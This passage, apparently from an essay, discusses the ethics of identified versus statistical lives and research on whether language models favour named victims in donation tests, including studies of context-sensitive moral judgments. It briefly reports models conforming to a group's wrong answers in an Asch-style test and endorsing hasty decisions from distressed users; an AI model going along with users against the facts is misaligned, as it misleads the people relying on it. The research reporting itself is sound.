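| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
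| 2 | Each child has a 0.1% chance of dying | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 1,000 children with a known genotype die | Certain death | Death |

Rüger explains Frick's argument with the example of one child, Ann. Suppose that life in full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to Ann, while Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99, so someone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child. If Ann dies, the government can still tell her parents that it did what was best for her, given what anyone knew at the time.

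Nobody can say this to the parents of the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 will certainly not protect. Frick therefore ranks Vaccine 2 above Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 above Vaccine 3. Vaccines 2 and 3 each lead to about 1,000 deaths, so counting lives gives no reason to prefer either.

Rüger replies with a case about 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25. Their thicker glass will stop the bullets but disfigure the people inside, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will save her. If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view therefore implies letting him kill the person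 in the weak box, and Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that acceptable.

Supporters of the ex ante view could accept this result. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) argues that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that many such acts together can amount to acting well towards a group. The dispute is over whether a reason that everyone would have accepted beforehand still justifies the decision to the person who dies.

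*Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, a 2015 collection edited by Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, includes essays on both sides. Frick, in *Treatment versus Prevention in the Fight against HIV/AIDS*, argues that the equal worth of all lives does not rule out giving priority to identified people. Otsuka, in *Risking Life and Limb*, argues that the strength of a complaint should depend on the chance that at least one person will suffer the harm. At least one child is practically certain to die with Vaccine 2, so on this account the complaint against it is almost as strong as the one against Vaccine 3.

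Verweij argues that contractualists can defend the rule of rescue only by ignoring the ex post complaints of people who die for lack of prevention. Those people lose their lives just as a patient who isn't rescued would, and there are more of them. Contractualists who leave out their complaints are assuming what they need to prove. The ex ante view also makes treatment depend arbitrarily on timing. If a health service commits its whole budget on Monday, patients who are already ill have the strongest claims, and someone who falls ill with the same disease on Tuesday may get nothing.

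The ex post view seems to forbid air travel or demand extreme precautions, because someone killed by a falling aircraft has a far stronger complaint than any passenger who would have had to stay at home. Verweij thinks this is unreasonable, but argues that contractualists can't easily explain why without adding up the small benefits to passengers. Tomi Francis objects that the ex ante view gives too much priority to identified victims and that the ex post view fails to respect the separateness of persons.

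A newer defence of the preference distinguishes people known to exist from people who may not. Zameska, in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that only actual people can give the reasons that contractualism requires, so a patient's point of view should take priority over that of someone who may not exist. This might justify helping a sick person before reducing a risk that may harm no one, but it doesn't seem to justify preferring Rokia to the 11 million Ethiopians in the statistical appeal, who were real people and already needed food.

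### When there is no fact about who was saved

Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, starts from the idea that some obligations are owed to a particular person. After a vaccination campaign, there may be no fact, not even an undiscoverable one, about which people would have died without it. Żuradzki reserves the word "statistical" for such cases. If the unknown woman in Alice's case were statistical in this sense, a rescuer who left Alice to die would only have raised four women's chances of survival from 75% to 100%, without saving any particular person. Hare thinks that, other things being equal, a large benefit to one person should come before moderate benefits to four people.

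This gives only a weak reason to save Alice. Hare says the obligation to aid two statistical people is stronger than the obligation to aid one identified person, so identification is only a tie-breaker. Frick gives identification more weight but, according to Żuradzki, still accepts that enough unidentified people can outweigh an identified one. Neither view could easily justify saving one named child instead of thousands of others.

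Żuradzki finds Hare's distinction arbitrary because it implies that a vaccine can be morally better or worse depending on whether it fails at random or because of an undetected gene, even if the same number of children die. Otsuka also denies that the case for preventing a harm is weaker when there is no fact about who the victim would have been.

### What a name or photograph adds

Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, describe identified victims as people or groups whom others know to be at high risk of great harm. The victims don't have to be named, and Daniels says that a very minimal form of identification is enough. The trapped miners would have the same claim to rescue if nobody had published their names and photographs.

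Both versions of Raiyan's eighth experiment describe a child who is already ill, so both children are identified in the sense that matters to these arguments. Calling one of them Rokia doesn't strengthen her claim. Any preference for her would have to rest on sympathy or on the other details in her story. Verweij warns that sympathy is a poor guide to fair allocation, because people may feel more of it for an attractive mother of two than for an unemployed man with few friends. Jenni and Loewenstein similarly reject giving priority to familiar victims, because who gets help would then depend on media coverage.

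Small and Loewenstein's token game fits the ex ante argument better than the appeal for Rokia does. Once a giver had drawn a number, one particular loser stood to receive the whole gift, and so had a stronger claim than any loser had before the draw. Żuradzki still thinks a bare number is too meaningless to be a reason to help one person over another.

### When the share is a good guide

A high share can be evidence that a programme works. If one drug cured 90 of 100 patients and another cured 120 of 1,200 similar patients, a doctor with 1,000 new patients should expect about 900 cures from the first drug and 100 from the second. But the relevant share is of the people treated, not of everyone at risk. A boat with 120 seats might save everyone it reaches and still save only 10% of the people in a flooded town. That low share is a sign that there are too few boats, which is no reason to send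 this one elsewhere.

The share of a group that is saved can also matter when the group is a community. If 90 of a village's 100 inhabitants survive, its school, customs and perhaps its language may survive with them. Jenni and Loewenstein accept that people might reasonably be more upset by a disease that kills a whole family, or many people in one small area, than by one that kills the same number across the country. This defence doesn't apply to people grouped only by a shared risk, such as everyone exposed to anthrax in a large city. It also can't justify a choice that changes with the group size stated in the briefing, because that figure doesn't affect the village's chance of survival.

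The ex ante view supplies a third defence. If nobody knows which individuals each rescue will save, saving 90 of 100 people gives everyone in that group a 90% chance of survival, while saving 120 of 1,200 gives everyone in the larger group a 10% chance. The strongest individual claims are then in the smaller group. This difference disappears if the chooser knows exactly who will survive under each option, because 90 people then have a full claim to rescue on one side and 120 on the other.

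If a question states the outcomes in full (who will live, whether the programme will run again and what will happen to each community), the percentage adds no information about effectiveness or survival. A preference for the larger percentage can then come only from something like the confusion between proportions and differences that Baron describes.

### Which test results would be errors

Some results would be errors on all of these views, while others are errors only if lives should simply be counted.

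| Test result | If lives are simply counted | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| A choice changes when only the printed group size changes and all the facts are known | Error | None |
| A gift rises when the same child, with the same need, gets a name | Error | None |
| Saving eight children is valued less than saving one of those eight at the same total cost | Error | None |
| 90 of 100 preferred to 120 of 1,200, with the survivors known | Error | Only if a community's survival is at stake |
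| 90 of 100 preferred to 120 of 1,200, with the survivors unknown | Error | Stronger ex ante claims |
| One identified person preferred to several statistical people | Error | Solidarity, concentrated risk or ex ante claims |
| One identified person preferred to one statistical person | No error | None needed |

A few philosophers, most famously John Taurek, doubt that anyone has a duty to save the larger number. They might allow a chooser to save the 90, but they wouldn't treat the 90% as a reason to do so.

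Most published questions leave out the facts needed to tell which row applies. Bartels's anthrax scenario, for example, doesn't specify which 225 people the drug would save in the first city or which 230 it would save in the second. An ex ante contractualist could therefore defend choosing the first city, but that defence would fail if the scenario specified which patients in each city would respond to the drug.

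## What the patterns show about a model's values

A model that gives Rokia more than an anonymous child in the same need may be making a mistake, but the gap alone doesn't show that it values named children more. The gap has at least four possible explanations. The model may be repeating a pattern from the human writing it learned from, or playing the human participant that the prompt asked for. It may have a preference of its own, meaning a stable tendency that guides its choices across many tasks, whether or not it feels anything. Or the answer scale and the wording of the appeals may have produced the gap.

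These explanations can overlap, because a model could learn a real preference from text, much as people learn many of theirs from each other. But the explanations lead to different predictions about what happens to the gap when researchers change the test.

| Change to the test | Repeats human text | Plays a participant | Has its own preference | Scale and wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the participant role | Gap remains | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | Gap remains |
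| Promise the same help in both appeals and lift the $5 limit | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap changes or disappears |
| Ask for rankings instead of dollars | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap may reverse |
| Invent an emergency unlike any charity appeal | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | Gap remains | Depends on the new wording |
| Have the model run a relief operation, with no mention of a study | Gap shrinks unless the task resembles an appeal | Gap disappears | Gap remains | Depends on the new task |

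### Checking the predictions

Raiyan tested the first of these changes in one of his ten experiments but published no results for it.

Indirect evidence suggests that role-playing strongly affects the answers of at least one of his models. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. GPT-OSS-120B never followed the group when the prompt described a routine task, but it did so in 83% of the critical trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer. This model also had one of the largest gaps in favour of the named child, $1.60, and the prompt may have told it that it was in a behavioural economics study. The gap could therefore come from the model imitating study participants. However, naming the experiment had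 almost no effect on two Llama models, so this explanation may not apply to models in general.

If models repeat patterns in human text, a base model should already favour the named child. The base version of Llama 3 70B did, and its preference was nearly as large in cents as the instruction-tuned version's. But the sixteen models together showed the reverse of the singularity effect, so they probably weren't repeating findings from psychology papers. Fundraising letters are a more likely source, since they often tell one child's story at length. That would also fit the finding that gifts rose with a full story but not with a name alone.

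Some evidence is consistent with models having a preference of their own. Six models favoured the named child at both temperatures, though one, Kimi K2.5, had few trials. When models divided $5 between Rokia and a general fund, Rokia received about two-thirds of what they gave away. However, all of these answers come from similar donation prompts, and in an earlier study, models' fitted utilities barely affected how well they wrote.

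Researchers could adapt the "Donation Bet" from *Value Leakage* to test this more directly. A model estimates an unknown quantity after being told that money will go to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. The researchers then swap the causes and see whether the estimates move. Some versions compare two well-known charities, and a new one could compare Rokia's treatment with the same treatment for an unnamed child. The model isn't asked to behave like a generous donor, so estimates that consistently moved towards the side that funds Rokia's treatment would be good evidence of a preference.

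The most direct evidence is for the effects of scale and wording. The named appeal promises specific help, unlike the statistical one, the $5 limit hides some differences, and supposedly identical baselines differ by about 20 cents. Wording also has large effects in other aid decisions. In *FairFund-Bench*, the median bonus for applicants who had redeemed themselves rose from $100 to $433 with a question about need and to $467 with one about merit.

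Wording of this kind doesn't explain the whole gap, though. When both prompts described one sick child and neither promised results, Rokia still received a little more when the prompt told her full story, although that story also revealed how ill she was. The size of the gap in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence about values. A full story probably has a smaller effect, but current evidence can't show whether that effect comes from imitation, role-playing or a preference.

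### Models that show no gap

Claude Opus 4.6 gave $3 to nearly every child and in response to every version of the statistics. Perhaps it weighs lives consistently, but a model that answers $3 to any charity appeal would produce the same results. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary how many lives a dollar saves, because a model that weighs lives consistently should give more when the money saves more people.

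A model can also give equal gifts because two biases cancel out. In the formula from the first section, one named child is worth *g* × *N*ᵇ times as much as one anonymous person out of *N*. With 11 million people in need and a *b* of 0.02, *N*ᵇ is about 1.38. If the model discounted named victims, with a *g* of 0.72, the named child and the anonymous person would be worth about the same. The model would look impartial in the donation test, but it would favour an unnamed child over a named one whenever each was the only person in danger.

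A model might also recognise the experiment. Rokia's appeal follows the 2007 letter almost word for word, and in most replies in Raiyan's study, models could define the identifiable-victim effect when the question named it. A model that recognises the test could even out its gifts to avoid a known bias, or it could reproduce the textbook result, as GPT-OSS-120B did with Asch's experiment.

Researchers can check for this by inventing a new version with the same structure. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* did so by replacing the lines with strings of made-up symbols. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of the textbook trials but 4% of the invented ones, so its conformity seems to depend on the familiar version. GPT-OSS-120B conformed in 97% of the textbook trials and 86% of the invented ones, so its behaviour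 mostly carried over. Raiyan's test with four additional children is a weaker check because the rest of the letter stayed the same.

The model may instead follow a rule about cost-effectiveness, which would fit the result that an instruction to think about lives per dollar closed the gap. But such a rule might not extend to decisions that don't involve spending. A model that has learned only to compare charities by cost could still favour a named child for the last seat in a lifeboat, whereas a model that gives every life equal weight would not.

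Finally, a model may show no gap because it gives named children less. Of Raiyan's models, excluding the base models and the three that gave almost everyone $5, seven clearly favoured the named child and four did not.

| Models | Average gift to the named child | Average gift to statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| Seven that favoured the named child | $4.57 | $3.62 |
| Four that did not (GPT-OSS-20B, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5.2) | $3.04 | $3.34 |

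The four models without the bias gave statistical victims an average of 28 cents less than the seven models with it. With so few models, this difference could be due to chance. But there is no sign that statistical victims were better off with the models that look more impartial, and the named children were clearly worse off.

### Why a reversed gap is not impartiality

GPT-5.2 gave statistical victims 68 cents more than the named child. Raiyan calls models with this pattern "rationally inverted" and suggests that they prefer utilitarian reasoning. But if $5 does the same good in both cases, someone who values every life equally would give the same amount whether or not the victim is named. Giving more to the statistical victims would make sense only if the money helped more people there, and neither appeal includes the number of people a dollar helps.

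The reversal was also unstable, since it appeared only at temperature 0.7. Raiyan suggests, but did not test, that training gave the model competing goals, helpfulness and utilitarian fairness, and that the temperature affects which one guides its answers. A simpler explanation is that the model's answers depend heavily on wording. At that temperature, its donations seem to have ranged from $3 to $5 across different wordings of the same statistics. A model committed to impartiality would be unlikely to change its donation by $2 because of a paraphrase.

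An impartial model should give the same amount when only the name changes, give more when more lives are at stake for the same money, and respond the same way at any temperature. GPT-5.2 responds differently at different temperatures, and nobody has cleanly tested the first two requirements.

### How easily context changes moral judgments

If small changes to a prompt can alter a model's moral judgments, an effect of names may not show anything specific about named victims. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) measures this sensitivity with dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

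Sauter and Schirmer rewrote 302 such dilemmas in up to three ways. One version spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life. Another described the victims' suffering vividly, for example by adding terrified screams. The third replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. They put the dilemmas to 22 models, with 60 answers per version spread over three question formats and both orders of the options.

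In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. All three changes made nearly every model more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The average effect was largest for consequences, followed by emotion, then closeness. Models that followed the rule more strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so a model's initial strictness did not indicate how stable its answers were.

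A survey of 132 people, using 20 of the dilemmas, found a different order.

| Change to the dilemma | Shift among people, in percentage points | Rank among models |
|---|---|---|
| Someone close is in danger | 12.2 | 3 |
| Vivid suffering | 10.5 | 2 |
| Good consequences made explicit | 8.3 | 1 |

On average, models responded more to explicit consequences than to vivid suffering, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they are simply more emotional than people. Some models were exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which responded most to emotion and closeness. Sensitivity also varied with a model's size and the amount of training text, but the study can't establish whether either is the cause. People shifted by 8.3 points in response to consequences, well within the typical range for models, so most models aren't unusually sensitive by this measure.

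A model that agrees with people on the original dilemmas may not shift its answers where people do. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65% of the dilemmas, the most among the models compared in detail. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on only 35%, yet its shifts matched people's better for consequences and emotion (correlations of 0.52 and 0.61, against GPT-4o mini's 0.40 and 0.50). With at most 20 dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

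Every change in this study added a reason to break the rule. A model that favoured whichever action had more text supporting it would show the same shifts, and Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not compare these changes with morally irrelevant ones. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, using dilemmas from the same source.

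Shaw and colleagues collected 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. The texts described things like a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell, but no events serious enough to excuse someone from their usual duties. They placed each text before 1,367 dilemmas, 500 short questions about everyday behaviour and 250 accounts of personal conflicts from Reddit, and gave these to GPT-4.1 and to small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

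Unpleasant texts generally made models less likely to follow moral rules and more likely to condemn other people. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest drop, becoming over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral action in clear-cut dilemmas, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones caused a drop of at most a little over 10 points in any model, so much of Llama's drop came from having any unrelated story in the prompt. In the short questions about behaviour, the distracting text was about sixteen times as long as the question.

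GPT-4.1's answers changed much less. The texts did not significantly change how it judged other people, though unpleasant ones still made it somewhat less likely to choose the moral action in clear-cut dilemmas. All four models are now old and three are very small, so the 30-point drop is a poor guide to current systems.

Emotional wording has affected larger commercial models in a different task. *Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement of Premature Decisions* (2026) compared neutral and distressed users in 324 conversations with six models. Distress raised the models' endorsement of hasty decisions by 12.9 points (95% interval 6.1 to 19.7). The conversations covered only three scenarios, so the average effect could be quite different in other situations.

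These results suggest adding a control to the donation experiments. Rokia's full story is much longer than the sentence about an unnamed child, and the extra length alone might raise donations. Researchers could compare her story with an equally long description of the medical centre. If both raised donations by the same amount, the effect would have little to do with identifying the child.

### Stated principles and actual gifts

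Models often state impartial principles when asked about charity in general. *The AIs seem like EAs*, a forum post from May 2026, reports where ten configurations of seven models said they would give money away. The title refers to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money or time does the most good. Five answers endorsed this approach, two of them by name, and two more drew favourably on its ideas or organisations. Eight of the ten put effective global health charities first. One answer called the cost of saving a life in poor countries "genuinely staggering compared to most other options".

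The same models might still favour Rokia when they read her appeal. Gemini 3 Pro named effective altruism as the right framework, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Raiyan's named child 87 cents more than the statistical victims. Claude Opus 4.6 endorsed doing the most good and showed almost no gap. The comparison is loose because the prompts and some model versions differ. Raiyan's two appeals also raise money for the same charity, so a principle for choosing effective charities doesn't determine how much to give in response to each.

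The post's author later added that the answers were more sensitive to the prompt than he had thought. His mother asked the models what they would "do with" some money, not where they would give it, and got fewer answers of this kind, partly because she used free versions. One commenter prompted Gemini as a parent whose son had just been to hospital and who wanted to help less fortunate families, and in a couple of tries it mentioned nothing like effective altruism. He suggested that most online writing about giving without a particular cause in mind comes from people close to the movement, so models may be repeating the most common answer to an unusual question. This is the same as the first of the four explanations for favouring Rokia, but applied to a principle that would count against favouring her.

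Another commenter runs a platform where AI agents donate to campaigns by people in need. Its four active agents had made 30 donations totaling about $187. That is far too little data to draw conclusions from, and he isn't an independent observer, but gifts like these are a better test of a model's priorities than its opinions about charity.

### Whether to match people or correct them

Raiyan argues that developers should correct the preference for named victims. He worries that models used in aid triage, grant evaluation and advice to donors will direct too much aid to people with detailed stories and too little to larger disasters. The case for correction is stronger for models than for individual donors, because one system may handle thousands of applications. If it has a slight preference for vivid stories, people who have nobody to write theirs will repeatedly lose out.

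Correcting these effects need not make a model less generous, since the utilitarian instruction raised the models' gifts to both kinds of victim. Deciding what to correct is harder. Nearly everyone can agree that a child should get the same help whether or not the child is named. But there is a real moral dispute over whether an identified person in danger has a stronger claim to help than a statistical one, and a developer who trains a model to ignore the difference is taking a side in it.

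The alternative is to make models respond to moral situations as people do. Sauter and Schirmer describe this position without adopting it. One reason for it is that human reactions may track obligations that a cost-effectiveness rule leaves out, such as a community's solidarity with trapped miners. People may also find it easier to predict and challenge decisions that resemble their own. One commenter on *The AIs seem like EAs* made the related argument that AI should reflect all of humanity's values, not those of a narrow, technology-centred group. Neither Sauter and Schirmer nor the commenter defends copying the identifiable-victim effect in particular.

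For the identifiable-victim effect, matching people may have the same result as correcting the model, because the large replications found no preference for identified victims. But people's choices can differ from their considered judgments. Most of the students Bartels studied said afterwards that the number of lives saved should have mattered more than the share saved, even though some of their own choices had favoured the larger share. A developer who wanted a model to match people would have to decide whether to match their choices or their considered judgments.

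A model that advises someone could instead follow that person's principles. Sauter and Schirmer come closest to this view, suggesting that a legal system may need to apply rules strictly, while a personal assistant may need to reflect a particular set of values. They also show that developers can adjust a model's sensitivity to context. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished a rewritten dilemma from the original, then added or subtracted it while the model answered. This strengthened or weakened the model's response to context and lowered its scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 percentage points.

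This approach suits private donations. A donor who wants to sponsor one child and follow her progress isn't mistaken about her own goals, and an adviser has no obvious reason to redirect the money. In an example from a commenter on the forum post, Claude treated zakat, the alms that Islam requires, as largely settled by religious rules, and suggested effective charities only for voluntary giving beyond it.

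It suits public decisions less well, because an ambulance service spends other people's money, and the people who die because of a bad allocation did not choose the principles behind it. Even private donors may need correction to follow their own principles. If they ask to save as many lives as possible, then lean towards Rokia after reading her story, they would presumably want the adviser to point this out.

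Researchers could test for this by stating the donor's aim in the prompt and separately varying whether the child is named. A good adviser would recommend sponsoring a child to a donor who wants a personal connection, and the charity that saves the most lives per dollar to a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible. Adding the child's name to the prompt would not change either recommendation.
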